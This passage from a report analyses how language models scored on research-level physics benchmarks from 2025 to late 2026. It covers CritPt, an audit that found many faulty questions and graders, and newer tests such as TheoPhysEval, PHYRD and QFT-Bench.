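Models score higher on the checkpoints than on the full challenges partly because many checkpoints are easier. In the published example, the final checkpoint repeats the full challenge word for word, and GPT-5 without tools failed it every time.

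The scores in the last column help show how much harm earlier mistakes do. They come from a version in which the model received the expert's answer to each checkpoint before starting the next, much as Pan had corrected GPT-4 between prompts. GPT-5's overall score rose by less than five points. The first checkpoint of each challenge is the same in both versions, so the gain on the later ones was about 7.5 points. This is a useful gain, but GPT-5 still failed four in five checkpoints when every earlier answer was right, so most of its failures arose within a single checkpoint. Small mistakes may still have accumulated there, since one checkpoint can require a long derivation.

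Zhu and colleagues also counted how many of the 70 challenges each model solved in at least four of five attempts. GPT-5 solved three this consistently without tools and seven with code and search, while no other model solved any. They describe this as a sharp drop and a sign that the models are unreliable, which seems too harsh for GPT-5. Its 5.7 percent score without tools represents 20 right answers in 350 attempts, and at least 12 of those came from the same three challenges. It could nearly always solve a few problems and hardly ever solve a large number of others. The description fits the weaker models better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave seven right answers and solved no challenge more than three times.

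### CritPt scores from 2025 to late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis reproduced the scores of Zhu and colleagues, then kept testing new models through the same grading server. The news site The Decoder reported the company's first results in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists the newest ones. One spring entry comes from Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), a harness that splits a problem among several copies of a model.

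| Date | Model | Tools or harness | Full challenges solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-4o | None | 0.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | None | 0.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | o3 | None | 1.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 2.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 | None | 5.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
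| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 | Code and web search | 12.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | None | 4.9% | The Decoder |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 9.1% | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 17.7% | Hugging Face |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | physics-intern | 31.4% | Hugging Face |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 35.7% | Artificial Analysis |

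The best score on CritPt without tools rose from 5.7 percent to 35.7 percent in about a year. Zhu and colleagues had noted how little GPT-5 improved on o3, and thought the benchmark might remain difficult for "a substantial amount of time". It has remained difficult for longer than the easier levels of TPBench did.

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places on the leaderboard, each with a different setting for how long it reasons. The lowest of the three scores is 32.9 percent, so if OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a score on the original CritPt, it is no higher than that.

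### New models, longer reasoning and tools

The rows without tools isolate the effect of new models fairly well. Google's models rose from 2.0 percent to 9.1 percent and then 17.7 percent. Anthropic's rose from 0.3 percent, one right answer in 350 attempts, to 35.7 percent. But GPT-5.1 got three fewer answers right than GPT-5 out of 350, so the two were probably about equal.

Some of these gains could come from longer reasoning, since a new model may reason for longer than the old one. Running the same model with and without reasoning is the best test of this. GPT-5 solved no challenges at its minimal setting, where it writes no working before its answer. At its high setting, it solved 5.7 percent and wrote about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of working per challenge. On the checkpoints, it scored 2.6 percent at the minimal setting and 15.3 percent at the high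 setting.

But writing more tokens did not guarantee a higher score. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 22,000 tokens per challenge, nearly as many as GPT-5, and solved 1.1 percent of the challenges. Gemini 3 Pro Preview used 10 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5.1 and scored almost twice as high. Later models evidently got more out of the same amount of reasoning.

By late 2026, at least the leading model had little more to gain from a higher effort setting. Fable 5.2 scored 32.9 percent at high effort, 35.7 percent at the next setting and 35.4 percent at the maximum. If Artificial Analysis ran each problem five times, as seems likely from the scores, the last two results differ by one answer out of 350.

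Letting GPT-5 run code raised its score from 5.7 to 10.6 percent, and web search added another two points. The small gain from search suggests that the answers are hard to find online. With code, GPT-5 did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro Preview did without it, so at that point running code helped about as much as switching to a newer model. A harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by nearly 14 points. A few months later, Fable 5.2 beat that result without one.

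Comparing the two DeepSeek models and the two settings of GPT-5 shows that reasoning was essential to the first gains. But nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise from 5.7 to 35.7 percent came from better reasoning training and how much from larger models or new data.

### The revised test

CritPt now has a revised dataset, CritPt v2, on which the leading models do better. Models now work in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can run code but cannot reach the internet. When v2 came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. All seven must therefore have scored at least 43 percent, more than any model has scored on the original. To keep the test useful, Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 problems towards its overall ranking.

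The difference between 35.7 percent and 43 percent or more does not measure progress, because both the tools and the dataset changed. Running code probably helped, as it did for GPT-5, and corrections to faulty problems or answers may also account for some of the difference.

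## How much of the low scores was the fault of the tests?

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32 percent on the original CritPt and 47 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) explains that such scores looked plausible because the hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation to do. But in a benchmark question, most of that decision has already been made, so the low scores needed another explanation.

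In a paper published in September 2026, Ansari, Sous and colleagues at Yale University re-graded six physics benchmarks and concluded that most of the answers marked wrong were not physics errors. Some questions left out information, some answer keys were wrong, and some graders rejected correct answers.

### How the audit worked

The six benchmarks were CritPt, CMT-Benchmark, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), and three collections from public sources. Of those three, UGPhysics has undergraduate problems, PHYBench runs from high school to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics mixes easy and hard problems from seven areas. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the main audit used only GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

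On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions without images, stopping at the first answer the grader accepted. The same procedure applied to the 100 PHYBench questions with public answers. The researchers also drew 100 text-only questions at random from each of UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, and allowed one attempt per question. The graders rejected the model's answers to 250 of these 502 questions, and physics PhD students reviewed all 250.

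The students had the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. They classed each case as a benchmark error (a faulty question or reference answer), a grader error or a model error. Two students reviewed each of 196 cases, and one student reviewed each of the other 54. The pairs disagreed on 56 cases, which a third review settled.

| Benchmark | Questions | Marked wrong | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
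|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

So The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) opens with the correct figure, 12 real errors in 250.

This count excludes CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. For those two, one expert checked each sampled question, whether or not the model had answered it correctly. The experts found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they checked and in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark problems. They attributed five errors to the model on CritPt and two on CMT-Benchmark.

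### Faulty questions and answers

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate review of Humanity's Last Exam, sorts defects by whether they are in the question, the final answer or the worked solution. Ansari and colleagues give examples of both wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions, but do not separate the two in their count of 143.

One HLE-Physics question has an impossible reference answer. An observer sees four distant stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4 for the second observer. The reference answer is −√2, but 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative.

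The right answer takes only a few lines. Going from one observer to the other multiplies 1 − cos θ for a pair of stars by one factor for each star in the pair. Now compare two products:

(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)

Each star appears once in each product, so both products change by the same overall factor. They are equal for the first observer, who sees six equal angles, and so they are equal for the second observer too. Rearranging gives

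(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + 1/√2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2. According to the reviewer, the reference solution had the correct algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong.

A CMT-Benchmark problem on the Ising model has less obvious faults. The Hamiltonian is

H = −Σ σᶻᵢσᶻⱼ + h Σ σˣᵢ + g Σ σᶻᵢ

where h is the sideways field and g is a field along the up-down axis. The solver has to pick the correct statements from a list of four. One of them claims a symmetry-breaking transition at some finite h. The answer key counted this as false, presumably because g destroys the symmetry. GPT-5.6 Sol counted it as true, which it is when g is zero, and the statement did not give a value for g.

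In another statement, the correlation ⟨σᶻᵢσᶻⱼ⟩ vanishes exponentially with distance at h = 10 and g = 1. This was true according to the answer key, but it is false as written. The field g gives every spin a small average ⟨σᶻ⟩ of about −0.1, so the correlation between distant spins approaches the product of their averages, which is a little over 0.01. The connected correlation, ⟨σᶻᵢσᶻⱼ⟩ − ⟨σᶻᵢ⟩⟨σᶻⱼ⟩, does vanish. The expert rewrote both statements and changed the key, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answer to the new version matched the new key.

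Other questions left out necessary information. One CritPt challenge asked for an energy without stating whether the interaction used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large, so two correct solutions could differ by a factor of four. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the time could not be determined, and the grader marked it wrong because the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds.

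The grader errors were mostly on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver slowing down under water, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers matched the reference in all four parts but scored zero. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two expressions, and it gave a correct formula no credit because the formula was arranged differently from the reference.

New tests have such faults too. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that GPT-6 Astra found mistakes in TheoPhysEval's human-written solutions.

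### Scores before and after

To correct the scores, the researchers dropped the faulty questions from the four pooled benchmarks and had a language model re-grade the rest. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired nearly all the faulty questions and dropped three. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Average score before | Average score after | Solved at least once in four attempts, before | Solved at least once in four attempts, after |
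|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 55.9% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | not known | 94.4% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 24.0% | 96.0% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 95.4% |

The News International wrote that scores rose from as low as 30 percent to as high as 94 percent. Its example is CritPt, but the 30 percent is an average over attempts, while the 94 percent is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in four attempts. Measured the same way, CritPt scores rose from 32.3 to 87.5 percent. On PRISM-Physics, scores started at 13 percent and the average reached 94.6 percent.

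The scores rose for different reasons on different benchmarks. On HLE-Physics, dropping questions is enough to explain the whole rise. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged the equivalent of about 96 right answers out of 202 before the correction and 91 out of 116 after it. On PRISM-Physics, dropping the 26 faulty questions could have raised the score only from 13 to 18 percent, so nearly all of the rise came from better grading. Better grading also explains nearly all of the rise on PHYBench.

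Repairs to the questions can't fully explain the higher score on CritPt, because GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the 35 of 56 challenges that the experts left unchanged. Its old score is equivalent to about 23 right answers in all, so it had solved at most 65 percent of those 35. Its new score is equivalent to about 47. Even if 19 of these were to the repaired challenges, the model must have solved at least 81 percent of the unchanged ones. Being able to run code probably explains much of the remaining gain. The Yale group allowed it, whereas the old score came from Artificial Analysis, which ran the original CritPt without tools. Mistakes in CritPt's private answer key could also have contributed, since the experts could not check the official answers and had to work out their own.

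### Weak points in the argument

The count of 12 model errors is best read as a minimum, because the students classed a case as a benchmark error whenever the question was faulty, even if the model had also made a mistake. Of the 107 rejected answers to sound questions, 12 were the model's fault. On HLE-Physics, 8 of 12 were. The audit also left out any HLE-Physics or PHYBench question that GPT-5.6 Sol got right on a later attempt, though someone who asks only once would still see those errors. On the corrected HLE-Physics set, about one attempt in five was still marked wrong.

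The students did not review any of the 252 accepted answers. If 5 percent of these were wrong, there would be about 13 more model errors, doubling the total. There is some evidence that accepted answers can also hide errors in the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 HLE physics questions from three slightly older models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. These steps are physics errors, though they don't affect the scores.

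The students could also see the model's response and an AI's opinion of it before they decided, so a fluent derivation may have persuaded some of them that the question was at fault. Yeadon and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in models. They asked seven models to look for errors in 82 solutions with wrong answers, and falsely told them that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Physicists are probably harder to mislead, but it would have been better for the students to solve the questions first. The CritPt experts did so, although they could use AI tools.

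Most of the 56 disagreements between students do not affect the count of the model's errors. In 34 of them, both students blamed the test and differed only over whether the question or the grader was at fault. The other 22 were about whether the model had made an error. Counting all 22 as errors would give the model at most 34 errors out of 250, or 14 percent.

Independent work also found many faulty questions, though perhaps a smaller share. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the answers to 14 of the 90 HLE questions in their main study and dropped another 11 because they were ill-posed or had several defensible answers. That is 28 percent, compared with 43 percent in the Yale audit. The two groups selected their questions differently, which may explain part of the gap. Both figures are far above 5 percent, which Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* gives as the upper end for AI benchmarks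 in general.

Removing faulty questions may also remove hard ones, because writers of long, specialised problems have more chances to leave out an assumption or make a mistake in the answer key. This is a serious problem for the HLE-Physics result, which depends on dropping 86 questions that the model had failed. It matters much less for CritPt. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 16 challenges missing from the corrected set, its average would still have been 68 percent. Anthropic separately had experts rewrite 31 of CritPt's 71 problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4 percent with tools.

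Rewriting a question can make it easier, however. In the repaired Ising problem, the statement about symmetry breaking now includes the condition g = 0, so the solver no longer has to notice the effect of g.

### The effect on measured progress

Faulty questions left in a test make progress look smaller than it is. If 40 percent of the questions are faulty and a model never gets credit for them, improving from 10 to 90 percent on the sound questions raises its score only from 6 to 54 percent. Strong models also become hard to tell apart, because most of the answers they still get marked wrong are on faulty questions. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original CritPt, as Sous notes.

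The rise in CritPt scores since 2025 therefore looks real and, if anything, understates the improvement. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 with code and web search scored 12.6 percent, or about nine of the 70 challenges. It therefore solved at most about a quarter of the 35 challenges that the experts later left unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol with tools solved at least 81 percent of those 35. The two runs used different answer keys, but the official key would need many mistakes to account for such a large gap.

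Flaws in the test also explain little of GPT-4o's low score on CMT-Benchmark. The model solved one of the 50 problems, so it failed at least 19 of the 20 that the experts found sound.

GPT-5's 30 percent on that benchmark is harder to interpret. A model can get credit for a faulty problem, so all 15 of GPT-5's right answers may have been on the 20 sound problems, or far fewer. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged the equivalent of 30 or 31 right answers, so about ten of those must have been on faulty problems. Finding out how good GPT-5 was would require running it again on the repaired problems.

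Some of the conclusions that physicists drew from individual mistakes in 2025 should also be reconsidered. The panel behind CMT-Benchmark said that language models violated basic principles, for example by predicting a symmetry-breaking transition in an Ising model with two fields. This was probably the problem that the Yale expert rewrote. If so, the language models' answer was defensible, and the panel's answer key contained a mistake about the same Ising model.

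## How well do the models of late 2026 do on new research-level calculations?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 90 percent on most of the corrected benchmarks, so finding the limits of newer models required new problems with unpublished answers. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues released TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 such problems, and the best agent solved 49 of them.

The test began in the spring of 2026, when Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than Raju had expected, Kagan-Kans reports, so Raju and a colleague began collecting problems from other physicists. In September, Raju told a colloquium that leading models could solve about 60 percent of them. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 percent,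 and corrections to the answer key then raised its score to 98 percent. The September figure was preliminary and the set was still growing, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

### What the problems are like

Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The researchers estimate that a world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

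Contributors sometimes took a result from their research notes, but more often they changed a parameter in one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied. The contributor could get the new answer by adjusting existing code or calculations, while anyone else had to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it. Supervisors often set exercises like this for new graduate students. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, because the techniques are known even though the results are new. Unlike the panel behind CMT-Benchmark, they did not make problems harder or drop them when agents could solve them.

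One of the shortest problems comes from computer simulations of flowing fluids. Shearing a fluid at a steady rate γ heats it, so the simulation adds a friction term that keeps the kinetic energy constant. For the part of the motion due to shear, the momentum p of each particle obeys

ṗx = −γpy − αpx,  ṗy = −αpy,  ṗz = −αpz

and the solver has to find how the friction coefficient α changes with time. Keeping the energy constant requires α = −γA/K, where A is the sum of px py/m over all particles and K is the sum of p²/m. Let B be the sum of py²/m, and write b = γ²B/K. Differentiating gives

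α̇ = b − 2α²,  ḃ = −2αb

These equations look awkward, but they become easy with a new variable u that starts at 1 and obeys u̇ = 2αu. The product bu is then constant, and so is ü = 2bu, which makes u a quadratic function of time. If α starts at C₀ and its rate of change starts at C₁, the result is

α(t) = (C₀ + kt) / (1 + 2C₀t + kt²), with k = C₁ + 2C₀²

The problem asks for α at t = 2 with C₀ = 0.75 and C₁ = 0.25. The correct answer is 3.5/9.5, or about 0.368, and all five agents in the test found it.

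### The Page time of a black string

A much harder problem took Raju himself about a day. It concerns a black string (a black hole extended along an extra dimension) in a four-dimensional space-time with negative curvature. Two surfaces called branes bound the space-time, each at an angle of π/10 from the vertical. As the black string radiates, the entropy of the radiation grows and then levels off. The solver has to find the time at which it levels off, called the Page time.

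In theories of this kind, the entropy is proportional to the area of a minimal surface, which is the smaller of two candidates. The first runs from the defect, where the branes meet, to a brane, and its area stays constant. The second crosses the horizon to the defect on the far side, and its area grows with time. The Page time is when the second area grows to equal the first.

Raju, Andreas Karch and others had solved the same problem in five dimensions in a paper from 2020. Reducing the number of dimensions changes the formulas in several places. In the usual coordinates, u is the distance from the defect, μ is an angle that runs from one brane to the other, and the horizon is at u = 1. In d + 1 dimensions, the function that describes the horizon is h(u) = 1 − u^(d−1), and the area of the surface that ends on a brane is proportional to

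∫ dμ √(u² + u′²/h) / (u sin μ)^(d−1)

The exponent d − 1 is 3 in the published case (d = 4) and 2 in the new one (d = 3). The temperature, (d − 1)/4π, changes from 3/4π to 1/2π, the value the problem specifies. An agent that copied the old formulas would therefore get both the areas and the unit of time wrong.

The new equations have no closed-form solution and are singular at both ends of the interval, so a solver has to expand the solution in a series near each end. The solver then uses the shooting method, which means guessing a starting value, integrating across the interval and adjusting the guess until the solution meets the boundary condition at the other end.

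GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem with and without web search. With search, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used the formulas from the 2020 paper without changing the dimension. Without search, these two and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash computed the lengths of curves, which would have been right in three dimensions, instead of areas. An expert would have spotted either mistake quickly, but someone who saw only the final number would have had little reason to doubt it.

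### How the agents scored

Each agent received one prompt per problem, with no hints, and could write and run programs on a small virtual machine. Chandra and colleagues limited each attempt to eight hours, except for four linked problems that had 20 hours in total. They ran the full set once with web search and once without. The costs in the table are for the runs with search, at the standard price per token.

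| Model | Harness | Solved with search | Solved without search | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra, which did best, produced about 18,000 tokens of output per problem with search, compared with 143,000 for Opus and 460,000 for DeepSeek.

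Some of the 50 problems mainly require numerical work, such as simulating a fluid or finding the energy levels of a cluster of spins. By a rough count, 28 depend mainly on a derivation. Astra solved all 28 both with and without search. Opus solved 26 with search and 25 without, and Gemini solved 21 with search. Classifying the problems differently would change the count slightly, but Astra failed only on a fluid simulation, a charge moving under modified electrodynamics, a search for a chain of dualities between two field theories, and the one problem that no agent solved.

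Opus made subtler mistakes than the weaker agents. In one problem, it used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the prompt. In another, it drew the wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges. Once, it reached its output limit without giving an answer. It solved 48 of the 50 problems in at least one of its two runs.

Web search made little difference to the scores. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Their best example is a problem about a black-hole-like geometry from a 2016 paper. The prompt gives values for the paper's parameters without explaining what they mean, so a human could not start without reading the paper. Astra and Opus found the right frequencies without access to the paper.

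GLM scored higher without search mostly because of the four linked problems, in which the agent builds a program to compute a crystal's electronic structure. GLM solved all four without search, but with search it made a sign error early on and failed them all.

### Wrong answers in the key and one unsolved problem

Astra first scored nearly 90 percent, so it had apparently failed five or six problems. The researchers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. According to Kagan-Kans, Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them, and each time Astra's original answer was right. Karch had written one of the faulty solutions. If the 90 percent refers to the same run, the experts' first answers were wrong for four or five of the 50 problems.

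It seems unlikely that Astra's argument misled the experts, although they knew it when they made these corrections and, like the students in the Yale audit, could have been swayed by it. The answers are mostly long decimals or sets of numbers, and Opus, a model from a different company, matched the corrected key in at least one of its two runs on 48 of the 49 problems that Astra solved.

The remaining problem shows a curve and asks for an autonomous differential equation that produces it. The equation can have at most five terms, with round coefficients and no derivative above the first. The intended answer is

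f′(t) = D^(1/5)f(t) − 5D^(1/3)f(t) + 500f(t − 1) + 550

Here D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend differentiation to orders between zero and one. The term f(t − 1) makes the rate of change depend on the value of f one unit of time earlier. Because f is −1.1 before t = 0, this term exactly cancels the constant 550 from t = 0 to t = 1. The right-hand side then jumps by about 550.

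Most physicists would not call this an ordinary differential equation, and Chandra and colleagues admit the problem may seem unfair. They kept it because researchers sometimes have to relax their assumptions to explain data. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well, but no agent found one. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

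### How far to trust the 98 percent

Each agent ran only once per track, which is not enough to rank the top two. An agent that solves 95 percent of such problems on average would score 49 or better about 28 percent of the time and 46 or worse about 24 percent of the time. The gap between Astra and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

Some answers may have leaked, because some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. One solution also became public, but only after the runs. Leaks probably do not explain much of Astra's score, because Astra correctly solved the problems where the experts had made mistakes, and a leaked answer to those problems would have been wrong.

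The grader received only final answers, usually numbers. Where the natural answer was a formula, the researchers added values for the solver to insert. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of light particle, turn into photons inside a solid. In the final version, the material absorbs energy only in units of 16.6 electronvolts, and the solver must give the rate for axions of 25 and 15 electronvolts. The lighter axion has too little energy, so its rate should be zero, but a solver who only inserts numbers into a formula could miss this. Converting formulas to numbers makes guessing very hard, but an agent can still get full marks with a faulty derivation. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience Astra "often" gets the intermediate physics right as well, which is weaker evidence than a systematic check.

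After the runs, they also found that two prompts did not fully specify the conventions, and they accepted every convention the agents had chosen. This could have raised the scores slightly.

In all 50 problems, a physicist had already turned a question into a definite calculation. Chandra and colleagues think that agents still have poor taste in choosing questions. The result is strong for calculations of this kind, because the problems were new and covered more fields than any one physicist knows, and the best agent solved nearly all of them without help.

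### PHYRD and the cost of an incomplete derivation

Another test from the same month, PHYRD, looks much less favourable. Zhang and colleagues graded derivations against a rubric, and no model completed more than 80 percent of the problems in either of the test's two sets. The first set, Reproduce, has 63 problems drawn from 16 published papers, including Juan Maldacena's 1997 paper that founded the holographic approach to gravity. The second, Discover, has 43 problems that each change a condition in a published result. The table gives the share of whole problems solved.

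| Model | Reproduce, no tools | Discover, no tools | Discover, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49% | 23% | 37% |

The rubric gives no partial credit within a part. The model has to state the requested result, derive it and give the conditions under which it holds. One problem concerns light rays in a space-time that is slightly distorted by two small functions, f₊ and f₋:

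ds² = −dx⁺dx⁻ + f₊(dx⁺)² + f₋(dx⁻)²

One part asks for the paths of the light rays by two methods: factoring the expression and solving a quadratic equation approximately. DeepSeek v4 Pro factored the expression correctly. It then wrote down the quadratic for the slope r = dx⁻/dx⁺, −r + f₊ + f₋r² = 0, and stated that the solutions agreed with those from the first method. It did not show that r ≈ f₊ for one ray or do the matching step for the other. DeepSeek would have passed a test that checked only final answers, but it failed this part, and therefore the whole problem, because it left out these steps, which take about two lines.

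GPT-5.6 Sol lost 31 parts on Reproduce, spread over 20 problems. Twenty of these parts were incomplete or lacked a supporting argument, seven had calculation errors and four had conceptual errors. The model therefore made a calculation or conceptual error in at most 11 of the 63 problems. Its answers to the other 52 or more, at least 83 percent, had no such errors, though some were incomplete or lacked a supporting argument. By contrast, 29 of the 47 parts that GLM-5.2 lost had calculation errors.

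GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Discover than on Reproduce, even though memory should help on Reproduce, where several of the papers are famous. The weaker models did much worse on Discover, where copying a published argument can lead to the wrong answer. One Discover problem starts from a paper on waves in layered materials and concerns the eigenvalues of a matrix. A projector is a matrix that picks out the part of a vector belonging to one eigenvalue. When two eigenvalues merge, their projectors grow without limit, but the sum of the two projectors stays finite. In the altered problem, two such pairs merge at the same point, and the sum for each pair also diverges. A solver who reuses the paper's argument will wrongly conclude that these sums stay finite.

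Tools helped most models on Discover, with DeepSeek and Qwen gaining the most, but DeepSeek still made errors that its software could have caught. In a problem about inflation in the early universe, two small parameters c and q shift the argument of a function F. The first-order shifts are cC and qQ, and the mixed shift is cqM. DeepSeek gave the coefficient of cq in the result as F′M. The correct coefficient is F′M + F″CQ, because the product of the two first-order shifts also contributes. Omitting F″CQ made three parts of its answer wrong.

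Some of the failures on Reproduce may be due to flaws in the test. All five models failed six of the problems, and on one of these they each got exactly two of the four parts right. Zhang and colleagues checked answers that disagreed with the reference solution before attributing the error to the model, but the Yale audit found that shared failures like these can come from faulty questions.

### QFT-Bench and the errors that remain

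QFT-Bench, a test by Liu and colleagues, has 75 quantum field theory problems that range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. Each problem has a single formula or value as its answer. The models worked from one prompt, without the tools that the agents in TheoPhysEval had. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems, five other models missed one each, and 12 of the 39 models scored above 95 percent. Among older models, GPT-4o scored 57 percent and GPT-5 scored 92 percent.

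These high scores depend partly on careful wording and grading. Liu and colleagues first tried the problems on Claude Sonnet 5 and used its responses to find missing assumptions and undefined notation. To grade the answers, a program first compared each final formula with the reference. It marked only 68 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers correct, because equivalent formulas can look very different. Claude Opus 5 graded the rest and marked them all correct. Human experts agreed with Opus 5's grades on 98 percent of a sample of 60 responses.

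Liu and colleagues had Opus 5 sort the wrong answers into four types. The table compares the better-scoring half of the models with the rest.

| Type of error | Better half | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23% | 47% |
| Calculation | 22% | 19% |
| Familiar result in place of the requested one | 23% | 13% |
| Instructions not followed | 32% | 21% |

These are shares of each group's errors, and the better models made far fewer errors in total. Almost a third of their failures came from not following instructions. Sonnet 5, for instance, found both vacuum states of a supersymmetric theory but lost the mark because it did not put them in a box.

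Familiar results led to errors even when a model had already derived the right answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 derived the charge a problem asked for, then multiplied it by the coupling e to match the usual normalisation, although the problem had fixed a different one.

GPT-5.6 Terra made a typical calculation error in finding the mass of the Higgs field. The problem writes the field as ρe^(iθ/v), and the model replaced ρ with v + h, where h is the deviation from the field's resting value v. The quadratic term in the energy function is then 2λ²v²h². The model took the squared mass to be 4λ²v², which is correct only for a kinetic term of ½(∂h)². The kinetic term here is (∂h)², so the squared mass is 2λ²v². The mistake made the final coupling too large by a factor of √2. Checking the units would not have revealed it, because the formula had the correct dependence on every mass and coupling.

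### Why the three tests disagree

Several models have results on more than one of these tests, which helps to separate the effect of the problems from that of the models. The table gives PHYRD figures for whole Reproduce problems and TheoPhysEval figures for the runs with search.

| Model | QFT-Bench | PHYRD | TheoPhysEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | – | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 68% | – |
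| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | – | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | – | 54% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84% | – | 42% |

Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM all did far worse on TheoPhysEval than on QFT-Bench, even though they could run code and search the web, so the TheoPhysEval problems must be considerably harder for them. Opus scored only seven points lower on TheoPhysEval. Gemini and Opus are level on QFT-Bench, so that benchmark would not help a physicist choose between them for a research calculation.

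For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between 99 percent and 68 percent is probably due more to grading. PHYRD counts a problem only if every part is right, and it requires full arguments as well as results. Counting only outright mistakes would raise the model's score on Reproduce to at least 83 percent, which would close about half of the gap. The rest could come from harder derivations, the number of parts or faulty references.

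PHYRD also used older models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the scores of 68 percent on PHYRD and 98 percent on TheoPhysEval reflect different models as well as different tools, problems and grading. Astra might do much better than 68 percent on PHYRD, but we can't tell from its TheoPhysEval score, because nobody graded its derivations.

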